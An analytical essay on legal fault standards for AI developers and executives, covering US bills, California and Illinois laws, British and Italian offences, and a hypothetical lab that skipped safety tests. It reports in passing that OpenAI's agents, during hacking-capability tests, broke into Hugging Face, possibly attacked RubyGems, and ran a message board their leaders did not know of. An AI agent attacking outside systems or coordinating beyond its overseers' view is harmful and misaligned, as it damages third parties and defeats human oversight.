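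In this summary, "recklessly" describes the agent, but courts have no way of testing software for a reckless state of mind. The sensible reading is that the operator must have been reckless, which fits Hawley's earlier description of the bill, in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), as making users liable for reckless deployment. On that reading, an office manager who gave an agent the company's passwords after hearing that it had attacked other systems could be liable, but one who had not heard this probably would not be.

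Developers would be liable, criminally and civilly, if they knew or had reason to know of an agent's hacking capabilities and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. They would need to know only what the agent could do, not that it was attacking anyone. This would remove the main obstacle to a hacking charge in a case like the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI was running a test of whether its models could exploit security flaws, so it could hardly have denied having reason to know that they might succeed. (The bill could not apply to that breach, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.)

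In court, the parties would therefore argue mostly about whether the safeguards were reasonable. Frontier labs routinely test their models for hacking ability, so for them the developer test is close to a reasonable-steps standard, although it starts with the word "knew". The alternative, "had reason to know", would matter more for a developer that had never run such tests.

Hawley had described a higher fault standard two days before the announcement. In a newspaper article summarised in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he said prosecutors should be able to charge companies that *know* their agents are capable of crime and fail to create reasonable safeguards. He may have been simplifying, but under that standard a developer could defend itself by saying it had never tested its agents for hacking ability, unless prosecutors could prove wilful blindness.

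### Whether executives could go to prison

Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly or "face prison time". The headline of his press release, distributed by Targeted News Service, carried the same threat against AI developers, but the headline of Hawley's release did not mention prison.

The two tests do not by themselves support Murphy's claim, because they apply to operators and developers, and MeriTalk's account of the bill mentions no separate offence for a chief executive or other officer. A company cannot go to prison, so the threat of prison is real only if prosecutors can charge a person.

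Individual liability under the bill depends largely on how it defines a developer. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes "whoever" commits its offences, which includes individuals as well as companies. If the bill's definition of a developer also includes individuals, a prosecutor could argue that an executive who directed an agent's development was one of its developers. That argument would apply at least as well to the engineers who built the agent.

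Prosecutors could also use the general federal law on aiding and abetting, but they would have to prove that the executive knowingly helped with the offence. An executive who knew that the safeguards were missing and ordered the test to continue might be guilty, but one who never asked about safeguards probably would not be. Convicting an executive based on position alone, as in *Dotterweich* and *Park*, would be harder. Those cases concerned food and drug misdemeanours, and courts would probably want clearer words from Congress before extending the doctrine to hacking.

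Murphy's claim could therefore be true, but only if the bill's definitions or a general rule requires proof of knowledge. Congress could settle this by stating which officers are liable and what they must have known or failed to do.

The operator test may reach an ordinary employee more easily than the head of a lab. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the people and companies behind a harmful agent, ending with the employee who deployed it, sometimes without the IT or legal department's knowledge. That employee plainly ran the agent knowingly, so prosecutors would only have to prove recklessness. The firm also notes that one large AI provider's contract terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms can shift the cost of civil claims, but they cannot transfer criminal guilt.

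Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November 2026, when Dickinson Wright published its analysis. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described the bill as introduced, but the senators said only that they had announced it. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative commentary, described it as unlikely to advance so late in the current Congress. Unfinished bills expire when the next Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors would then have to start again.

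Even if the bill passed, investigators might not use its lower fault standard. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026) reports that FBI director Kash Patel told Hawley at a September hearing that the bureau needed to pursue people who created models intending to commit a crime. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone at OpenAI had such an intention.

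### California's abandoned perjury clause

Early versions of SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have made one executive personally responsible for a lab's account of its safety work. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Each year, the developer would have had to certify under penalty of perjury that it had complied, and its chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign the certification. Perjury is a felony in California and carries up to four years in prison.

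Opponents warned that developers could go to jail. Their more careful argument was that nobody fully understood these models' risks, so an officer who honestly certified a model as safe might appear to have lied if an accident followed. Wiener replied that a person commits perjury only by knowingly lying, so a mistake would not count.

Wiener was right that an honest mistake is not perjury, but California's perjury law also covers something close to wilful blindness. Under section 125 of the state's Penal Code, an unqualified statement that someone does not know to be true counts as one they know to be false. Suppose the safety head in the invented lab had certified under this law that all eight tests had run. Sincerely believing it would be a defence, but a prosecutor would have a case if the safety head had signed despite realising that nobody had checked.

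A certificate also makes proof easier because it has one author, who has vouched for specific facts on a specific date. Carlos Abarca's written attestation helped the regulator in the same way in the TSB case. But the person who signs may know less than the people who ran the tests. If the testers keep bad news out of the certificate, the signatory has a good defence, and the testers have not certified anything themselves.

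Wiener removed the perjury penalty in August 2024. The amended bill still required a senior officer to sign a statement of compliance, but had only civil penalties. Wiener said critics had misrepresented the clause and that civil penalties were enough to deter lying. He may have understated the effect of the change, since the officer who signed would have been the one prosecuted for perjury, while the remaining penalties applied mainly to the developer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were.

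### Laws and promises that leave individuals out

California passed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, in 2025. Its main penalties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act has a similar design. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers from some claims. An accord that AI executives signed at the White House has no legal penalties.

| Text | Status | What must be proved | Penalty or effect |
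|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | The developer failed to publish or follow its safety framework, failed to report a serious incident, or made a materially false or misleading statement about its risks | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, against the developer |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar failures by the developer | Civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, against the developer |
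| SB 3444, Illinois | Proposed in 2026 | To succeed in a claim over a catastrophe, that the developer acted intentionally or recklessly | Developers that were neither intentional nor reckless would have a shield |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Nothing, because it is voluntary | None |

SB 53 legally requires a company to follow its own safety framework. If staff skip a test that the company promised in its framework, California can seek a penalty without proving that anyone suffered harm or knew the test was missing. This avoids the many-hands problem only by holding the company liable instead of individuals. Lawyers can still use records created under SB 53 against a person in another case, and the law's whistleblower rules may encourage witnesses to come forward. A weakness is that each lab writes its own framework, so a cautious lawyer may advise it to promise a holistic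 judgment, which is much harder to enforce than a promise to run eight specified tests.

Under SB 53, a developer avoids a penalty for a misleading statement if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A company can therefore still be penalized for an honest but careless statement. The perjury clause in SB 1047 would not have punished an officer for making such a statement.

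Under ordinary negligence law, the victims of a disaster could argue that a sensible lab would have run the missing test. Illinois bill SB 3444 would require them to prove more, at least that the developer saw the risk and went ahead. In the invented lab, that would help a company whose managers had never compared the test plan with the results. It would also help those managers if the bill's protection covers a developer's staff. If it does not, victims would have a reason to sue individuals instead. According to the Los Angeles Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI labs were asking for a "liability exemption" and that he opposed one.

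The chief executives who signed the White House accord on 29 September accepted that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely. Roll Call reported that the document set out "layers of controls and audits" and that President Trump called it "morally binding". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound.

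Blumenthal is right about enforcement, but the accord could still be useful as evidence. An executive who signed a public commitment to audits would find it harder to say later that nobody in the industry thought audits were needed.

Other bills in Congress would produce evidence without setting a fault standard for individuals. Slabe notes that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would add transparency reports, incident reporting and independent audits. A bill by Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to test advanced AI. Test records could show that an executive had received a warning, as the food regulator's letters did in *Park*.

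### Offences for individuals in Britain and Italy

Britain has gone further, though not for the testing of AI models. The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates search engines and services on which users share content, including some chatbots. Ofcom, the regulator, can demand information from a company and require it to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure it complies. If the company then commits an offence, such as giving false information, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it is also guilty. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the manager knew the information was false. The manager has a defence if they did not know that the company had named them.

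A separate offence covers children's safety. Ofcom must first find a breach and issue a decision telling the company what to do. If the company disobeys certain parts of the decision without a reasonable excuse, it commits an offence. A director or manager is also guilty if they consented to or connived at the offence, or if it resulted from their neglect. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

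This order of events avoids the vagueness of an offence such as "inadequate testing", because the regulator first tells the company what it must do, and the offence is disobeying. However, executives face little risk of personal liability for the original breach. If an AI lab released a dangerous model but complied with the order that followed, none of its managers would have committed this offence.

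Italy's proposed offences come much closer to punishing a safety shortcut in itself. Law 132 of 2025, its national AI law, directed the government to create offences for failing to adopt or update security measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI systems. The omission must cause a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the state, but negligence would be enough and no one would have to be harmed.

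The Italian law also requires the government to specify when individuals are criminally liable, taking account of how much control they actually had over the system. That would leave an executive who had a say over a release more exposed than an engineer who had none. But the law only authorises the government to create these offences by decree, within twelve months of the law coming into force on 10 October 2025. It is unconfirmed whether the government has adopted the decrees, and prosecutors cannot charge anyone with the new offence until one is in force.

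### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge, instead proposes convicting the company for poor precautions. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the company had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include use inside the lab, so the offence would cover tests like OpenAI's. The company would then be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

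He models his offence on a British one from 2023, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud to benefit it, unless it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. He describes his version as in substance a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. He rejects strict liability because it might deter useful work and because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses.

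Slabe also considers a simpler reform, Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to treat an AI's acts as the company's own, as US law already does with employees' acts. Slabe objects that the quality of the company's safeguards would then not affect its guilt, and that courts would still have to find a guilty mind somewhere. The offence he proposes requires no guilty mind, either in the software or in any employee.

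The reversed burden is much fairer to a company than it would be to a person. Slabe supports it because the company has the evidence. An individual defendant often does not, particularly after leaving the company, and may be unable to obtain the messages that would show what they did.

Slabe doesn't propose an offence for officers, even though he helped to introduce workplace manslaughter laws in Australia under which negligent officers faced up to 25 years in prison. He expects a company's conviction to affect its officers' careers and reputations. That may work for a chief executive who is publicly associated with the company. It would matter less to a manager whose part in weakening the company's precautions never became public, although a trial of those precautions might well reveal it.

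### Personal liability for leaders who know the risk

Tsetis (2026), in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, argues that Slabe's kind of liability is not enough. Giorgos Tsetis co-founded the hair growth supplement company Nutrafol and invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI. He thinks fines on AI companies are often so small relative to revenue that they become another business expense, while executives stand to make billions. He wants personal consequences for leaders who release systems they know pose serious risks, and for those who underfund safety teams, ignore their warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal.

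His investments give him a financial interest in the subject, though it is not obvious whether personal liability would help or hurt them. It could slow the companies he has money in, but he also believes it would make the public trust them more, as he says it did with his supplements.

The fault standard Tsetis proposes does not fit his best argument. He says that being personally liable at Nutrafol made him worry about dangers not on any checklist and make sure bad news reached him early. Food and drug law can have that effect because an executive may be guilty without knowing of the violation. If AI executives were liable only for risks they knew about, bad news would increase their legal exposure, and some would prefer not to receive it. His complaint about underfunded safety teams is closer to a reasonable-steps standard, which would suit his purpose better.

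Tsetis also overstates the gap when he writes that nothing yet holds the people at the top legally accountable. Sam Altman is a defendant in several civil cases under ordinary law, although no reported ruling has found him personally liable.

### Innovation and competition with China

Opponents of these proposals usually argue that liability would slow American AI companies while Chinese ones catch up. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Joni Ernst said the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind China, and Senator Rick Scott made a similar point, according to Roll Call. RedState warned that heavy penalties would have a "chilling effect" in what it called a cyber-arms race.

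There is some truth in the argument from competition. Tsetis himself says that personal liability makes an executive more willing to slow down or refuse, even when a competitive advantage is at stake. Supporters of liability cannot promise that it will change decisions without delaying anything. But the argument is weaker against a rule that requires only reasonable safeguards, because a court can consider the burden of a precaution when deciding whether a sensible developer would have taken it. An agent that breaks into American companies would also do little to help the United States compete with China. None of the senators estimated how much delay such safeguards would cause.

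Another objection is that developers should not be liable for crimes other people commit with their products. RedState compared the Hawley–Murphy bill to holding a car manufacturer liable because robbers used its car to get away. Patel likewise said the FBI could not punish people who had lawfully created something that a criminal then altered. The comparison is fair when a criminal tells an agent to hack a bank, and Congress could reasonably narrow the developer's liability in such cases. It fits the Hugging Face breach poorly because no outside criminal instructed the agents and they were still in OpenAI's own tests.

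Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that participants at a Congressional Internet Caucus panel in October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent simply because its AI agent broke the law. They also discussed compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks. Such insurance would pay victims without proof of fault, which makes it attractive when the harm is large and the evidence is thin. But it would not identify who had skipped a test, and executives would have less reason to find out if the insurer covered the whole loss.

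At the September hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm took nearly the opposite view, urging Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Strict liability would make it much easier to recover money from companies. But it would be a poor model for imprisoning individuals, because a manager who had insisted on every test could be convicted along with one who had cancelled them.

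## How the knowledge and reasonable-steps standards compare across the cases

The new AI bills differ over how much a prosecutor must prove about a person, and the older cases differed just as much.

| Case | Fault standard | Burden of proof | Most senior person pursued | Outcome | Evidence that decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Herald of Free Enterprise*, 1990 | Recklessness about an obvious and serious risk | Prosecution | Managers ashore | All acquitted | No witness from another shipping line called the system obviously dangerous |
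| *Dotterweich*, 1943 | Position | Prosecution | Company president | Convicted; fines and probation | His responsibility for the business that shipped the drugs |
| *Park*, 1975 | Position, unless powerless | Prosecution, including on power once the officer raises it | Company president | Convicted; fined $250 | His admission that he was responsible for everything; the regulator's letters |
| *DeCoster*, 2016 | Position; one judge also required negligence | Prosecution | Owner and chief operating officer | Three months in prison each | Guilty pleas; years of positive salmonella tests |
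| TSB, 2023 | Reasonable steps | Regulator | Chief information officer | Fined £81,620 | A supplier's letter and his own attestation |
| Uber, 2023 | Recklessness, after a charge of negligent homicide | Prosecution | Test driver | Pleaded guilty; probation | Video and streaming records |
| Boeing, 2022 | Intent to defraud | Prosecution | Chief technical pilot | Acquitted | A few messages of disputed meaning |
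| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Negligence and strict liability | Plaintiffs | Chief executive | No reported ruling | None yet; the parties dispute why the tests were short |

Every senior executive in the table who lost did so under a standard that did not require knowledge. Eight cases are too few to show that a knowledge standard never works against senior executives. The former chief executive of Magellan Diagnostics, for example, admitted offences that involved intent to defraud. In the food cases, inspectors had also already documented the conditions, an advantage unrelated to the fault standard.

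### Four standards applied to the invented lab

The table shows who would be liable under each standard for the imaginary offence described earlier, releasing a model without running all eight specified tests. The invented lab ran six. The last column gives the verdicts already explained under the *Park* doctrine.

| Person | Knowledge | Reason to know | Reasonable steps | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
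| Chief executive | No | Probably not | Arguable | Probably |
| Product head | No | Arguable | Probably | Probably |
| Evaluation lead | Yes | Yes | Probably | Arguable |
| Engineer | No | No | Probably not | No |
| Safety head | No | Probably | Yes | Yes, if the release needed the safety head's signature |

The evaluation lead is the only person who knew that tests were missing. To meet the knowledge standard, prosecutors would also have to show that she knew the release was going ahead without them, and the fact that she dropped them to meet the launch date is evidence that she did. Under the reasonable-steps standard, the case against her is that she told nobody. She could not extend the deadline, but emailing the safety head a list of the missing tests would have given her a good defence.

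The engineer knew about the warning but had no reason to think that other tests were missing, and recording the result may have been all the job required. If the offence were instead releasing a model despite a warning result, the evaluation lead would lack the relevant knowledge and only the engineer would have it. Under a knowledge standard, the legislature's choice of which precaution to write into the offence therefore partly determines who is at risk.

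The safety head knew that a six-week review had taken ten days. A specialist should have realised that part of it had probably been skipped, so the safety head had reason to know. The reasonable-steps case is stronger, because asking one question would have revealed which tests had run. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Carlos Abarca of TSB for much the same failure.

The product head knew the same fact about the schedule but might honestly have believed that extra staff or computing power could fit eight tests into ten days. That belief makes reason to know harder to prove, but it is a weak defense under the reasonable-steps standard, because anyone who cuts a safety review by three-quarters should ask what will be lost.

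The chief executive's position varies most between the standards. Nothing the chief executive received suggested that tests were missing, so the knowledge standard is not met, and a reason-to-know standard probably isn't either. Under the reasonable-steps standard, much depends on how the lab normally worked. If it had a procedure for telling the chief executive about shortened reviews, and a summary signed by the safety head reported no problems, relying on that summary might be reasonable. A chief executive who set the date without ever asking how long the tests took would have a much weaker defence.

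### Where knowledge sits in a company

In the invented lab, the people who know about the shortcuts rank well below those with authority. Some of the real cases look similar. By OpenAI's account, on-call responders knew about the agents' message board in June 2026, but the leaders above them did not. Boeing's engineers knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but no published evidence shows what senior managers knew.

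Other cases do not fit this pattern. Some P&O managers knew that ships had sailed with their doors open, but the captains did not. Uber had records of 18 test drivers breaking its phone ban, while each driver presumably knew little about the others. The DeCosters had years of positive salmonella tests from their own barns.

This may be because the people involved knew different kinds of things. Whoever does the work is usually best placed to know about a particular lapse, such as a test that did not run. Managers are better placed to see a pattern, because they receive reports from many ships, drivers or warehouses. A charge that requires knowledge of a particular lapse will therefore tend to fall on the people doing the work, while a charge of recklessness can reach managers if they saw the pattern and carried on.

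Warnings sent upward can disprove the hypothesis, but only if a particular person received them before the decision and they described the danger that later materialised. The food regulator's January 1972 letter to John Park met both conditions before the second Baltimore inspection. The captain's request for indicator lights reached P&O's managers, yet prosecutors could not prove that the risk of a capsize was obvious. Before the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI's preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group that time would be short. The group learned from this that its review would be limited, but not that the model had any particular fault.

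Warnings also lose detail as they move up a company, because each manager summarises for the next, as the safety head did, and a summary may leave out the fact that mattered. Warnings that reached executives are probably overrepresented in the decided cases, because prosecutors are more likely to charge an executive when they have found a letter addressed to that executive.

### The case for requiring knowledge

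The objection to convicting officers because of their position is that a conviction expresses blame, which is also an argument for requiring knowledge. A manager who releases a model knowing that a required test never ran has chosen to put other people at risk, while one who never heard about the test may only have been bad at the job.

People also need fair warning of what the law forbids. A rule against knowingly releasing an untested model is easy to follow because it applies only to facts the person already has. "Take reasonable steps" gives much less guidance until a court or regulator explains it. In September 2026, US senators were discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, but Reuters could not immediately establish what would count as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to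 commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). A manager could fairly object to being imprisoned under a standard that its drafters had not yet defined.

The objection is stronger when the penalty is more severe, because a regulator can refund a wrongful fine but nobody can undo a year in prison. Some capable people might also refuse safety posts if an honest misjudgement about test schedules could lead to prison. Bankers made a similar prediction about the reversed burden of proof, but Parliament repealed that rule before anyone could test the prediction.

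### Leaders who do not ask

Any knowledge standard has the same weakness as Tsetis's proposal, because it gives executives a reason to discourage bad news. They may do so without planning to. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. That research found that the industry's governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance procedures.

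The usual legal remedy is to treat wilful blindness as knowledge. The leading modern American authority is *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a US Supreme Court patent case about deep fryers. SEB had patented a fryer in the United States. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, bought an SEB fryer that was made for sale outside the United States and so carried no US patent markings. It copied everything except the cosmetic features and supplied the copy to the American company Sunbeam. Pentalpha also hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, without telling him it had copied SEB's. He missed SEB's patent and wrote an opinion saying that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

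SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent, a claim that requires the defendant to know that the induced acts are infringing. A lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a known risk as enough. The justices rejected that test and required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. They still upheld the verdict against Pentalpha by eight votes to one. The majority could see no motive for keeping the lawyer uninformed except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability" (quoted in IPBiz, *J. Kennedy a minority of one in Global-Tech decision*, 2011). Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, writing that "Willful blindness is not knowledge".

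*Global-Tech* was a civil case, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) suggested that the test could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

A lab executive could easily do what Pentalpha did. Suppose an executive suspects that a model has failed a test, hires outside evaluators to certify it, and keeps the test log from them to avoid having the failure confirmed. That would probably meet both requirements. But nobody in the invented lab is wilfully blind. The safety head failed to ask a question, which is not obviously a deliberate action, and nothing shows that the safety head thought tests were probably missing. The chief executive had even less reason to suspect anything.

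*Global-Tech* therefore extends the knowledge standard only to leaders who suspect something specific and take care not to confirm it. Their suspicion is also hard to prove, because someone careful enough to avoid a report is unlikely to write down why. The Model Penal Code is broader because it requires no act of avoidance. It counts a person as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe it does not. That would cover a manager who thought a test had very probably been skipped and signed anyway, but not a leader who had never thought about the tests.

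### The case for reasonable steps

Under a reasonable-steps standard, failing to ask can be a breach, so an executive gains nothing by staying ignorant. The standard also fits what senior people do, since they seldom run tests but decide who checks the work, how long it may take and which reports reach them. Those decisions leave evidence in job descriptions, schedules and signed documents, so a regulator can prove its case without finding a message that shows what an executive knew.

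The reasonable-steps standard can give a particular person the duty to bring together facts held by different people, none of whom knew enough to be at fault. Unlike liability based on position alone, it does not make executives liable for a disaster if they did their jobs properly.

But if records are the best defence, managers will produce them. TSB's board had a 972-page memorandum and signed attestations from its executives, and the migration still failed. Kierans and colleagues want AI labs to document more, citing research with judges, lawyers and insurers in which thorough governance records could significantly reduce a nuclear operator's liability. That gives a company good reason to keep records even if they never change a decision. Kierans and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend documenting how a company weighed risks against other goals, and why.

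Paperwork does not always protect the person who signs it. The PRA used Abarca's attestation against him because it showed exactly what he had accepted and on what basis. A regulator could also ask what a manager did after receiving bad news. Several years of files would be weak evidence of care if no test result in them had delayed a release.

### Judging with hindsight

By the time a court or regulator considers whether someone took reasonable steps, something has usually gone wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how much knowing the outcome changes people's judgement. They had 76 Stanford undergraduates listen to a half-hour recording, with slides, about whether the city of Duluth should employ a drawbridge operator in winter. The operator could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river.

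The question had a numerical answer. Under a well-known formula for negligence, a precaution is required if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the loss. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cause $1 million of damage, so the city should hire one if the annual chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10 per cent.

One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing before any flood. A second heard it at a trial, after the city had decided not to have an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. A third heard the same trial, but the judge warned them about hindsight and asked them to imagine other ways events could have turned out.

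| Group | People | Thought the precaution was required |
|---|---|---|
| Planning hearing, no flood yet | 25 | 6 (24%) |
| Trial after a flood | 26 | 15 (57.7%) |
| Trial after a flood, with a warning about hindsight | 25 | 14 (56.0%) |

People who knew about the flood were more than twice as likely to think the city should have hired an operator. They also estimated a higher chance of a flood. The judge's warning made no significant difference.

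The experiment has limits, most of which Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge. The students decided alone instead of deliberating as a jury, and nobody told those at the trial that the bakery had the burden of proof, which might have made them more cautious. A trial may also encourage people to look for someone to blame in a way that a planning hearing does not. The defendant was a city, so the result might differ for an individual. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in a real case, but its direction is more reliable because the article cites studies that found the same bias in surgeons and physicians. Those studies also suggest that regulators' expertise may not protect them from the bias.

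*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* also describes a separate problem, outcome bias, which leads people to assume that anyone who causes an accident was careless. Someone could estimate the original risk correctly and still make that mistake.

OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on 7 July 2026 would be an obvious candidate for both. According to Dickinson Wright, independent researchers have linked a swarm of OpenAI's agents to a May attack on RubyGems, a software registry. OpenAI says it is investigating. Anyone who now knows about RubyGems and Hugging Face could easily think the manager who approved the restart should have expected trouble. A fair judgement would have to use only what that manager knew, or should have found out, by 7 July.

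A knowledge standard reduces hindsight bias but doesn't remove it, since a juror who knows about the disaster may read too much into an old message. Enforcing the rules before anyone is hurt would work better. If a regulator penalised a manager for skipping a required test in a release that caused no harm, knowledge of a disaster could not bias its judgement.

### What counts as reasonable care at a frontier lab

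Courts have had few chances to say what care a frontier lab owes. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, May 2024) found little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models. The lawsuits over ChatGPT may change this, but no reported ruling has yet defined adequate testing.

Published safety frameworks and technical standards could fill part of the gap. Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. Kierans and colleagues argue that this can give legal force even to voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

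Meeting the industry's usual standard is not a complete defence, however. In a 1932 American case, a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver, as was common at the time. The court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without one. A lab that skipped a cheap and useful test could also lose, even if all its competitors skipped it. Courts also usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient.

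A lab's own framework is a less reliable measure, because the lab decides what to promise. If negligence meant only breaking the framework, a lab that promised eight tests and ran seven would be worse off than one that promised none. Comparing several labs' frameworks would help, because if all the major labs commit to a test, a manager who drops it without recording a reason will struggle to call the decision reasonable. But these frameworks leave much to judgement, and they seldom specify how many days of testing are enough or which employee must refuse to continue.

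Laws may gradually make the comparison easier. Tam's *United States*, a summary of the new rules, reports that California already requires large developers to publish their frameworks and that Illinois has introduced annual independent compliance audits starting in 2028. Auditors who examine several labs could learn what careful ones do. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for mandatory federal risk frameworks, but describes the timing as uncertain because different parties will control Congress and the White House.

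Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would require large developers to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and accept regular reviews by registered outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. A developer that drafts the rules has an interest in choosing ones it already meets. The evaluators' records would still be valuable evidence, because they would not depend on what the lab's managers chose to write down. But the bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which could remove other sources of evidence.

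Until experts agree on norms for AI safety, the best reasonable-steps cases against AI executives will be about failures that can be proved without that agreement. People can disagree about how to test a model for biological risks and still agree that whoever approves its release should ask which tests the lab ran.

### Matching the standard to the penalty

A legislature could use both standards by imposing fines and industry bans for failing to take reasonable steps, and reserving prison for knowledge or recklessness. The heaviest penalty would then require proof of the most serious fault, and regulators could still act on ordinary management failures without proving what someone was thinking.

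Recklessness is the better standard for prison sentences. Under a knowledge standard, a product head who thought tests had probably been dropped and went ahead anyway would escape conviction unless prosecutors could prove wilful blindness. Participants in the October panel that Keith reported pointed out that some criminal statutes already accept recklessness.

Fines may be too small to matter. Abarca's fine was about a tenth of what TSB paid him in a year. A similar penalty would mean little to a founder with shares worth billions, and an employer might reimburse it unless the law forbade that. A ban is harder to pass on. It can also harm a person more than three months in prison would, so a regulator should need solid evidence before imposing one, even in a civil case.

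Another objection is that the split would be too lenient when many people die. English courts can already imprison someone for gross negligence manslaughter without proof that they knew of the danger, and the DeCosters went to prison for what the court considered negligence. A legislature could keep an exception for gross negligence that causes death, but prosecutors would have to prove that the risk was obvious beforehand, which they failed to do in the *Herald* case.

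The split would also preserve some of the incentive not to ask. An executive who never asks about the tests risks a fine, while one who asks, learns that two are missing and releases the model anyway risks prison. But the second executive could avoid both penalties by running the tests. Ignorance would therefore help only someone who intended to release the model whatever the answer, and that person is the most likely to meet the test for wilful blindness. A more serious problem is that the evaluation lead, who knew the most but had the least say in the decision, would be at greater risk of prison than anyone above her.

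The AI Agent Accountability Act would not separate the penalties in this way. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face the same test in criminal and civil cases, and having reason to know would be enough to meet it. If courts applied that test to individuals, a manager could be convicted for a misjudgement that in British banking would lead at most to a fine or a ban. The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general sue to block developers and operators that commit or attempt a hacking offence. Such a court order could stop a dangerous test without anyone first deciding which employee deserved punishment.

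## How to keep liability from falling on junior staff

A sensible fault standard will not protect the evaluation lead in the hypothetical lab if investigators never investigate her superiors. Prosecutors choose whom to charge, and they often rely on evidence that the company gathered for them.

### Who faces charges when a company settles

The most detailed figures come from *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (Garrett, 2015), by Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University. He studied 306 agreements that US federal prosecutors made with companies between 2001 and 2014. All were deferred or non-prosecution agreements, the two kinds that Boeing later signed. Prosecutors charged officers or employees in connection with 104 of them, or 34 per cent.

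The 104 cases produced 414 individual defendants, mostly middle managers. They included 26 chief executives, 28 chief financial officers, 13 presidents and 59 vice-presidents. Of the defendants, 308 pleaded guilty or lost at trial, but only 128 of them went to prison, for an average of 40 months. Another 52 had their charges dismissed before trial and 11 were acquitted. Prosecutors therefore failed against about 15 per cent of defendants, a rate Garrett considers far higher than usual for federal white-collar cases.

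In at least 78 of the 104 cases, prosecutors charged employees but not the chief executive. These counts do not prove that prosecutors charged the wrong people. Companies have many more middle managers than chief executives, so a fair list of guilty people would probably contain more middle managers too. Whether too many chief executives went uncharged depends on what they did, which the counts do not record.

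In September 2015 the Justice Department tried to change the pattern with the Yates memo, named after the deputy attorney general who issued it. The memo denied companies any credit for cooperating unless they handed over all relevant facts about individuals' misconduct. *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (Garrett, 2019) found no meaningful change afterwards. From 2001 to 2018, individuals were charged in connection with 27 per cent of agreements (134 of 497). Much of the fall in this share is explained by a large batch of lenient settlements with Swiss banks in 2015, none of which led to individual charges. In 2017 and 2018 the share was 32 per cent. Garrett's headcounts for the earlier and later years do not quite add up, so the shares are more reliable than the numbers of people. A later deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, admitted that the department had sometimes not strictly enforced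 the policy because doing so would have impeded settlements.

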